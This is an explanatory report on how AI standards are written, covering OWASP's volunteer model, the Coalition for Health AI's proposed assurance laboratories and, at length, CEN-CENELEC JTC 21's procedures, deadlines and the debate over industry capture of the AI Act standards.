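An employee's time can cost a company more than a sponsorship. If an engineer spends one day a week on a council's work for 48 weeks, at $800 a day, the company contributes $38,400 of time, slightly more than the price of OWASP's most expensive sponsorship. The sponsorship buys a logo, while the engineer can write the text and may eventually earn a binding vote. A rule that keeps sponsors out of governance doesn't limit this larger contribution. A security vendor can treat the engineer's time as research or marketing, but a freelancer who gives up the same 48 days loses the income.

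This can change who does the writing even if nobody is turned away. Imagine that 100 vendor employees and 900 other people are interested in a project. If 30% of the vendor employees keep attending but only 2% of the others do, the meetings will have 30 vendor employees and 18 other people. Vendor employees will make up over 60% of those present, though they were only 10% of those interested.

OWASP's working habits probably add to the effect. Someone who checks the project's chat only at weekends can miss a 72-hour deadline for objections. Initiative leaders have to report every two weeks, and the monthly open meeting starts at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when it is past midnight in Singapore. Measuring how much this matters would require OWASP to publish attendance and edits by employer. The civil society experts on JTC 21 face a similar problem with time and travel.

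OWASP's licence still limits vendors' influence because it lets anyone copy and adapt the Top 10, so a group that thought vendors had distorted it could publish a rival version. The list also probably wasn't designed to sell prompt filters, since the 2026 edition recommends building applications on the assumption that filters will fail and someone will eventually fool the model. Developers can follow much of that advice without buying anything, by giving an agent fewer tools and permissions.

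The advice suits some vendors better than others. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, told ReversingLabs that developers should spend less on protecting a model's inputs and more on limiting its access. That may be sound engineering, but it would also move money towards companies like FusionAuth. When vendors compete, a drafting group can be full of commercial interests that partly conflict.

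Volunteers also write rules that few vendors would pay for. IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency that a buyer or an accident investigator can ask for, including records of what a robot did before it hurt someone. A manufacturer gains little from making its failures easier to investigate. Academics like Winfield could work on the standard because universities reward public service and publications, so here too an employer partly paid for the time.

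### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI is more contested because its leaders wanted a network of laboratories to test products, as well as volunteers to write guidance. Universities and hospital systems, including Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, started the coalition in 2021, and Microsoft and Google joined early. By 2025 it had nearly 3,000 member organisations, whose staff made up the working groups that drafted its guidance.

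The plan appeared in the medical journal JAMA as *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024). A model that works at one hospital may fail at another with different patients or equipment, and a small hospital lacks the data and staff to check. The proposed laboratories would test models on data from many places and publish the results. The article's co-authors included Brian Anderson, the coalition's chief executive, and two federal health officials.

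Critics objected that large hospital systems, which have the patient data needed to run such laboratories, also develop and invest in AI products. A start-up might have to show its model to a competitor, pay for the test and wait for the competitor's verdict. At a congressional hearing in 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican representative from Iowa, said the arrangement looked like an attempt at regulatory capture. If hospitals or regulators had required the laboratories' approval, incumbents would have gained control over who could enter the market, which Stigler thought every industry wanted.

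The coalition replied that start-ups were members too and had the most to gain from shared testing, because they rarely have access to varied patient data. Its draft criteria for certifying laboratories, published in October 2024, required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' intellectual property. A start-up that learned its assessor was also a competitor would still need a different assessor. The coalition could have answered the objection more directly by assigning laboratories at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, and excluding those with a competing product.

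The critics had identified a conflict of interest in the plan, but no case of a laboratory treating a competitor unfairly. The plan also lost political support in autumn 2025, when Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the federal health department, made clear that the Trump administration did not back the coalition. By then the coalition had found a partner outside government in the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 the two organisations published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI, and a voluntary certification for hospitals was to follow. The coalition entered 2026 with no federal mandate for its laboratories, but it could reach hospitals through an organisation whose approval they already needed.

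## How does CEN-CENELEC turn the AI Act into a standard?

Like OWASP, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 depends on experts who give their own or their employers' time, but its documents can gain a legal effect that OWASP can't give to a Top 10 list. CEN and CENELEC, private associations of standards bodies and electrotechnical committees from 34 countries, set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and Danish Standards runs its secretariat. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but it mostly leaves open how a provider should achieve them, so the committee's job is to fill in that detail.

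The table follows a standard from the Commission's request to its citation in the EU's Official Journal. It relies mainly on the rules in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026).

| Step | Who may speak | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission request | The Commission, standards bodies and interest groups it consults | The Commission issues it; CEN and CENELEC members vote on accepting it | The request |
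| National mirror committee | People whom the national standards body admits | The national body, under its own rules | Varies by country |
| Working group | Experts whom national bodies and observer organisations appoint | The group works by agreement and refers problems to JTC 21 | No drafts |
| JTC 21 | National delegations and observers | Delegations, by consensus or, failing that, by majority | No drafts |
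| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies, by weighted vote | The draft |
| Formal vote | National bodies | National bodies, by weighted vote | The result, while the voting report goes to members |
| Commission assessment | Commission officials and their advisers | The Commission | The eventual outcome |
| Citation | The Commission | The Commission | The decision, and the standard on request |

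### From the request to a draft

A standardisation request is a legal act in which the Commission asks for standards on particular subjects by a deadline. The Commission can't cite a standard in the Official Journal without such a request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026). The AI Act request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC can turn a request down, so the Commission depends on their cooperation.

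No company has a vote in JTC 21. Each country has one delegation, normally of no more than three people at a meeting, which must present a national view that "takes account of all interests affected by the work". The national mirror committee settles that view, and CEN-CENELEC lets each national body decide how much weight to give an AI company's comment relative to a trade union's.

The working groups do most of the writing, and their members serve as individuals rather than as national delegates. An engineer at an AI company can help write a clause in a working group, defend it in their country's mirror committee and perhaps represent the country at JTC 21. The company itself never votes, so the voting rules are little help in working out who shaped a text.

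Several organisations can take part without a vote. European Commission officials registered as "European Counsellors" attend plenary and working group meetings and point out conflicts with the Act, but they do not draft. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the consumer organisation ANEC can send an observer to the committee and experts to the working groups. If they lose an argument there, they can try again through sympathetic members of the national mirror committees.

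The chair of JTC 21 has no vote either, but decides whether a draft has enough support to go forward. The chair is supposed to seek unanimity first and then consensus. If both fail, a simple majority of countries can send the draft on, and the committee has to record any sustained opposition.

Outsiders can't follow this work closely because CEN-CENELEC restricts working documents to participating organisations. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) says that current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. Confidentiality may help experts compromise, since nobody has to defend an abandoned proposal in public. It also makes it hard for researchers to find out who proposed a change, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss require for a charge of capture. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to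 make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Enquiry and formal vote

The public first sees an official draft at the enquiry, when the document's number gets the prefix "prEN". The enquiry lasts 12 weeks, and CEN-CENELEC can extend it by four. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries. The Greek body, for instance, posted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard on quality management, online. Each national body also votes on the draft.

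JTC 21 must then decide how to handle each comment. If it accepts technical changes, the revised text normally goes to a formal vote, which has traditionally lasted eight weeks. National bodies can approve or reject the text but can't negotiate further changes, and they must give reasons if they reject it. Once a European standard passes, members must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

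Both votes are counted the same way. A standard that CEN leads, such as prEN 18286, needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and those supporters' countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. When the Commission has requested the standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU countries plus Norway and Iceland.

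Imagine that Germany (83.5 million people), France (68.5 million) and Italy (59.0 million) vote against a draft and everyone else votes for it:

| Count | Members in favour (55% needed) | Population in favour (65% needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 31, or 91% | 417.3 of 628.3 million, or 66.4% | Pass |
| The 29 EEA members | 26, or 90% | 245.1 of 456.2 million, or 53.7% | Fail |

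When the counts give conflicting results in this way, CEN's Technical Board, where every member has a delegate, discusses the draft. If the board can't reach consensus, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote. So the three countries could stop the standard if they kept opposing it.

Germany and France couldn't block a draft alone, because the other EEA members would still represent 66.7% of the population. If Austria, with 9.2 million people, joined them, support would drop to 64.7% and the draft would fail. Small countries can also block a standard if enough of them vote no. The 14 smallest EEA members have less than a tenth of the EEA population in this count, but if they all voted no, only 15 of the 29 members, or 52%, would be in favour.

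The United Kingdom and Türkiye have large populations but can't override the EEA members, because CEN adopts the standard if the EEA count passes, even if the wider count fails. BSI's experts can help write a standard for the AI Act, and BSI can vote on it, but the British vote can't decide the result.

### What a citation changes

The Commission checks whether a published standard accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it. Citation gives the standard the presumption of conformity. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that the Commission also agreed to assess the standards requested for the Act before they went to enquiry. This early check makes it less likely that the Commission will reject a standard after years of work. It also gives the Commission a say before most of the public has seen the draft.

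Two makers of recruitment software could both comply with the Act, one by following a cited standard and the other by using its own methods. If a national authority doubted the first company's compliance, it would have to presume that the company met the requirements covered by the standard unless it could show otherwise. The second company would have to explain why its methods were adequate. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that departs from it takes on more work and legal risk. The Commission can also withhold the presumption from part of a standard by citing it with a restriction.

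### Are these private documents law?

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). James Elliott built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the building, and the Irish courts traced them to pyrite, a mineral in the stone that can make it swell. The contract relied on an Irish version of a harmonised European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

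The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the citation gave the text legal effects. The judges also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. A company that follows a cited AI standard may therefore have a strong answer to a regulator and still lose a customer's claim.

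If a standard is part of the law, people have a good argument for being able to read it for free. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards and annulled the refusal.

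The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling in a decision on standards for medical devices, noting that people may request access to harmonised standards under the EU's rules on public documents. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, and standards bodies still sell them. But a charity that can't afford an AI Act standard can now request access to it once the Commission has cited it. The ruling is much less useful to somebody who wants to change the standard, because it concerned finished standards, not the drafts and comments behind them.

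### Missed deadlines

The Commission issued its request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so JTC 21 began work on the request while legislators were still negotiating the requirements. The request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In May 2024, two consultants at Danish Standards still expected the standards in early 2025 (Hilding and Fischer, 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*). The Commission amended the request in 2025 to refer to the final Act, but the drafts were already late.

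That autumn, CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards tried to speed up the work. On 30 September they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the request, and in mid-October they adopted two exceptional measures, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Small groups of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and any draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a formal vote.

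CEN-CENELEC's ordinary rules already allow a committee to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. But under the exception, if JTC 21 skipped the formal vote, it would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing right after publication.

This could make the enquiry much less useful to outsiders. Suppose a disability charity noticed that a draft let providers of speech recognition software skip tests on people who stammer. JTC 21 could publish the draft anyway and consider the comment for the second edition. If the Commission cited the first edition, a provider that had skipped those tests could benefit from the presumption of conformity in the meantime. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard or restrict the citation, but the charity would then depend on officials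 to act on a comment the committee had postponed.

National bodies would also lose their second vote. Under the normal procedure, a country can support an imperfect draft at the enquiry and vote against the final text if the committee ignores its comments. Without a formal vote, it has to decide at the enquiry. Some countries might respond by voting no then, which could cause the delay that the measure was meant to avoid. The drafting groups would also be restricted to people who were already active, so an organisation that had only recently found the money to send an expert would have trouble joining one.

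CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as "exceptional and temporary". It points out that the working groups would still receive each draft for final comments, that the enquiry would stay open to all stakeholders, and that the boards had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests. These safeguards answer part of the objection to the small drafting groups, though experts have less influence commenting on a nearly finished text than writing it. The open enquiry is a weaker answer to the second objection, which is that comments will arrive in time for the enquiry but too late to change the standard.

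Delaying the standards would also leave each provider to work out for itself what the Act required, and small companies would find that hardest. At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The shortcut is proving less exceptional than CEN-CENELEC suggested. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* announces that direct publication after a positive enquiry will become the default for all European standards in the first quarter of 2027. The general version is stricter than the one for AI, because the committee must have considered all comments and must hold a formal vote if it makes technical changes. CEN-CENELEC is also cutting that vote from eight weeks to four.

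### EN 18286, the first to finish

JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted the quality management standard, which went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, about seven weeks after the target date in CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025). This was the first test of the new measures, but the committee does not seem to have used the shortcut, since a later entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026.

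If the enquiry and the formal vote both ran for their normal length, JTC 21 had about 12 weeks between the two to deal with comments and prepare the final text. It probably made technical changes in that time, because without them the draft could have skipped the vote and gone straight to publication. Anyone with both versions could see what changed, but not who asked for each change.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. National bodies then published their own editions, and BSI announced the British one on 23 July. The presumption of conformity followed only on 14 October, when the standard became applicable under Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The process took almost three years and five months from request to citation.

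The word "harmonised" caused some confusion in the meantime. Under EU law, a standard is harmonised if a recognised body adopts it at the Commission's request to support EU legislation, so EN 18286 qualified before its citation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but the catalogue listed it as "Not Harmonized" while it was awaiting publication. Following the standard gives a company the presumption only once the standard is cited, whatever its label.

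CEN-CENELEC connects EN 18286 mainly with Article 17 of the Act, although it also claims that the standard "changes everything". Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. An annex to the enquiry draft matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider relying on the standard needs to check the final version of that annex and any restriction in the Commission's decision. It needs other evidence that its product meets the Act's separate requirements on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, which the remaining standards are supposed to cover.

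### The remaining drafts and the postponed rules

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is probably the most important of these, because providers have to identify a system's risks before they can choose safeguards. It was still a working draft when EN 18286 went to enquiry. JTC 21 later submitted a version dated May 2026 for enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

Other drafts were further behind. The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, was still a working draft in the spring, when JTC 21 gave participants five weeks to comment on it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed prEN 18288, which classifies computer vision tasks, among its drafts for public enquiry in July 2026. After JTC 21 met in Winterthur in early October, a CEN-CENELEC news item described the AI Act standards as on the "final stretch".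 The October 2025 measures were meant to make them available by the end of 2026.

The delays also affected the law. The Act's main rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, a year later. A Council of the EU text of the amendment (2026) lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among the difficulties in applying the Act. The Official Journal of the European Union published the final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline.

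The amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Job applicants and borrowers must therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections, partly because a committee they didn't elect was late. This doesn't show that anyone on the committee wanted the delay. JTC 21 had to write standards for a new law on a changing technology, and it started before the law was final.

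The new dates still leave little time. The Commission cited EN 18286 about four months after the formal vote closed. At that pace, a standard would have to pass its final vote by the end of July 2027 to provide a presumption of conformity when the first high-risk rules apply. Providers would then have no time to adopt the cited version before the deadline.

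## Has industry captured JTC 21?

CEN-CENELEC does not publish the names or employers of the people who wrote EN 18286 and are still writing the other standards for the AI Act. Critics suspect that a few large technology companies dominate the work. The European Commission considers industry's strong presence reasonable and points to the consumer groups and trade unions that also take part. Both sides have had to estimate who the members are.

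### The count of 143 people

*Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, counted JTC 21's participants in detail. The observatory is a campaign group that investigates business lobbying in the EU. It asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants but got no response, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom others clearly described as taking part, and a few more from online profiles for talks and conferences. The resulting list had 143 names.

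| Who they represented | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55%. The other 29 could be officials or staff of standards bodies, but they could also include people from trade associations, which would raise industry's share.

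The observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts at the time. If it had exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, companies and consultancies would have made up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the other 57 worked for them. So the count alone can't prove that industry had a majority.

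Relying on people who declare their own membership could bias the result in either direction. A consultant may advertise a seat on the committee to attract clients, while a civil servant has less reason to mention it. But a company trying to influence a standard quietly might ask its staff not to post about it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, and several of its sources thought the list looked accurate, but it couldn't confirm everyone's membership.

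Press coverage left out some of these qualifications. Euronews (2025) described the 143 as the members taking part in JTC 21, as though the list were complete. It also reported at least three representatives from Google, but the observatory had found at least one current employee and two who had recently left.

The count is stronger evidence of a large industry presence than of dominance by "Big Tech". More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person each. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one, for a total of at least 11, compared with 13 people from civil society. If these four companies dominate the committee, they do so by some means other than headcount.

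The national committees matter more for the votes, because they decide the positions that delegations take to JTC 21. A few publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee, while 4% of the members came from civil society. Industry had a similar majority on the British committee, where only two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. These figures come from official lists, so they are more reliable than the LinkedIn count, but they cover only three countries, one of which is outside the EU.

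### How a company could gain more influence than its seats suggest

A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen a company's expert defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

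Having one company's employees in several national delegations could matter a great deal in a committee that works by consensus. If seven people from one company support a clause, the chair may think seven countries do. It could also be harmless, since colleagues often agree about technical questions and JTC 21's formal rules still give each country one delegation. To tell which, a chair would need to know who employs each speaker, but participants in a meeting hear only names and countries.

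Consultants make it even harder to identify the interests involved because they don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people in the observatory's sample. Some sources said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. This is an allegation, and the observatory did not publish a contract or name a client.

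Companies can also influence the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said work often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and if the group builds on that text, the company will find the final standard easy to follow. Büthe and Mattli's research on other standards makes this plausible. Starting from a company's policy would also be an ordinary way to write a first draft, because civil society groups with no AI systems of their own rarely have a tested procedure to offer.

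A few people probably do most of the work. An officer in one national committee estimated that about 20 members follow the work and at most five write. That would favour people whose employers pay for their time, as in OWASP's project. The estimate comes from one anonymous person and covers only one country.

Some of the companies' roles are easier to confirm. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but one anonymous expert said they can influence others through a well-timed question or a lukewarm statement of support. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted JTC 21's February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the national body hosting a plenary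 chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

Much of the account of these tactics rests on interviews with a little over ten people, several of them anonymous. The anonymity is reasonable because, under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who else took part unless they have consent. But readers can't tell whether two anonymous experts saw the same incident, or whether one had lost an argument and resented it. The named critics came from consumer, civil liberties and trade union organisations, which often oppose the companies the critics described.

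### The Commission's different answer

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants". On 14 March 2025 JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire about the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the committee's working groups. By February 2026 the Commission was citing evidence that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

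A change in method or definitions is a simpler explanation than a change in membership over those two months. The Commission had no official figures when it made either statement. The results of the questionnaire are on CEN-CENELEC's closed online platform. The Commission's public summary doesn't give a response rate or a separate total for any group, and it doesn't define "independent".

The two surveys could describe nearly the same committee and still disagree about who has the majority, depending on who counts as independent. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people belonged to neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 65 counted as civil society, public authorities, academics or independents, and only seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, that side would have 72 people, a majority. A freelance consultant who advises several AI companies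 might honestly choose that label.

Uneven response rates could also make the answers unrepresentative of the committee. Suppose a committee has 120 members from industry and 80 others. If 40% of the industry members and 70% of the others answer a questionnaire on inclusiveness, industry will have 60% of the seats but only 46% of the answers (48 of 104). There is no evidence that this happened, but the Commission's summary does not rule it out.

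The Commission also argued that a strong industry presence is reasonable whatever the exact share. Someone has to turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a test an engineer can run, and people who build AI systems are more likely to notice when a proposed test doesn't work. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission added that JTC 21 clearly had more experts in consumer protection, labour and fundamental rights than the groups writing standards for other safety laws. This is probably true, though most of those laws concern physical products and raise fewer questions about discrimination.

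### The societal bodies and their money

EU law gives four European organisations a right to take part in standards work on behalf of interests that commercial members might neglect. The table shows the average yearly EU funding the European Commission reported for each, which covers all their work on standards, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU funding per year | Part in JTC 21 |
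|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |

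The most influential of these posts is probably convenor of the operational group, which belongs to Small Business Standards. The convenor leads the group and judges whether its members have reached consensus. The group drafted EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the largest companies running everything, but small businesses are also part of industry. A start-up that sells recruitment software may dislike a costly bias test as much as Microsoft does, even if the two disagree about how much paperwork a standard should require.

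ETUC and ANEC represent people whom AI systems can harm. Their task group on inclusiveness publishes a newsletter and has proposed ways to widen participation, but it doesn't decide what an AI provider must test. ETUC and ANEC depend on their experts in the working groups to influence those requirements. ETUC's grant has to cover its work on every European standard that affects workers. The grant would pay for three experts if each cost €120,000 a year, including travel.

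The Commission says EU grants offset most of these organisations' costs, but concedes that they still struggle with the length of the process and the expense of taking part. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. Even JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

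Other civil society groups have joined, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit. Civil society participants told the observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups. This is evidence against complete exclusion, because participants who had achieved nothing would have little reason to claim influence to a group that wanted to expose corporate control. Dornier was more cautious and wanted to see what survived the votes.

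### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In August the Commission answered the request for documents, saying that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations.

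The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested documents for inspection, including a list of members with their employers. The Commission had told the observatory in January that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings on harmonised standards.

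The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check the results before citing them. Seven of its officials had registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. But CEN-CENELEC's platform showed them only which national body had appointed each expert. The Commission had earlier described the members' list as including contact details, so officials could probably have guessed some employers from email addresses, but not a consultant's clients.

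The observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the committee's technical knowledge with them. This is a strong argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could name their employer and stay on the committee.

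The Commission argued against disclosing drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. It said that they are not part of EU law, so the ruling that opened up finished standards does not apply to them, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC commercially. The claim of commercial harm is easier to accept for a nearly complete draft, which might compete with the standard that national bodies sell, than for a list of employers.

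In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), Anjinho acknowledged the Commission's detailed response of 12 February but pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

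The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman announced the request two days later.

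The Commission can cite the outcome as support for its supervision, but not as proof that JTC 21 is free from capture. The Ombudsman examined the conduct of an EU institution, not that of CEN-CENELEC or the companies. A committee could be under the influence of a few employers even if the officials supervising it had done their jobs properly.

### What happened to the texts

The clearest dispute over content was about the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An anonymous expert who worked on both international and European AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. If JTC 21 had used the standard, companies already following it would presumably have had little to change.

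According to the same expert, the international definition of risk could have let companies balance human rights against profit. A bank might then have weighed the harm of wrongly rejecting loan applicants against the money it saved by deciding faster. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until JTC 21 considered it for use under a law.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The Commission also rejected the international standard, and the result was EN 18286. The companies had the editor, the existing text and a head start, but if the expert described their aim correctly, they didn't get the standard they wanted.

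Companies may have influenced JTC 21's standards through the international standards they resemble. Corporate Europe Observatory found from JTC 21's progress dashboard that more than a third of the standards in development closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. But as the Commission pointed out, European experts also helped write many of those texts, so JTC 21 may have kept a clause because it was good. A line-by-line comparison of EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 would show how much of the international text JTC 21 kept, but not why.

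The dispute also delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they preferred to keep the work at the international level, where civil society has even less presence. The delay benefited companies that were not ready for the AI Act, but it hurt those that needed to know what to build. The experts who refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 also contributed to the delay, since accepting it would have been the quickest way to finish.

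In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft against a checklist. The checklist included criteria such as whether each standard agreed with the legislation, left no room for arbitrary choices and used tests that others could repeat. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

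The European Commission's criticism of the drafts is weak evidence of capture. Drafts with too little detail would suit companies that want freedom to interpret them, and Hallensleben said that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. But the Commission did not say whether the drafts had too little detail or too much, or who had proposed the passages it criticised. Several groups of part-time experts writing about a new law at once might also produce poorly coordinated standards. The review shows at least that the drafts had serious problems after almost two years of work, and that somebody outside the drafting groups was checking them.

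### Applying the capture test

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a specific account of the public interest, a shift away from it towards industry's interest, and evidence that industry intended the shift and plausibly caused it. The composition figures show only that industry is present, which meets none of these requirements.

The evidence on process is more worrying. Large companies can join several national committees, employ people to do the drafting and lead delegations, and neither the public nor the Commission knows whom the consultants represent. This gives the companies the means to steer a standard, though it doesn't show that they have succeeded. The October 2025 shortcut, which gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts who were already active, probably gave more influence to whoever had the most time.

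To meet the test, critics need evidence about the text. For ISO/IEC 42001, they have a baseline in Article 17 of the AI Act and one expert's account of what the companies intended. They have no evidence of a shift from that baseline, because JTC 21 and the Commission both rejected the standard as a ready-made answer. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any clause in a JTC 21 draft that protected the public before industry weakened it.

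The baseline is much less clear for other parts of the Act. Article 9 requires providers to reduce a system's risks until the remaining ones are "acceptable", but people can disagree in good faith about how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed experts developing the Act's standards, as well as civil society organisations. It concluded that neither the legislation nor the standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions that such requirements raise. It is very hard to prove that a standard has moved away from the public interest when no one can agree on what the public interest requires.

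The Commission's final check should catch a standard that plainly falls short of the Act. It will use its own staff and the Joint Research Centre for this check, whereas for earlier standards it used Ernst & Young, which also has people in JTC 21. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a standard. But the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. If two test methods are both adequate and the committee picks the one Google already uses, Google gains an advantage and the Commission has no reason to object.

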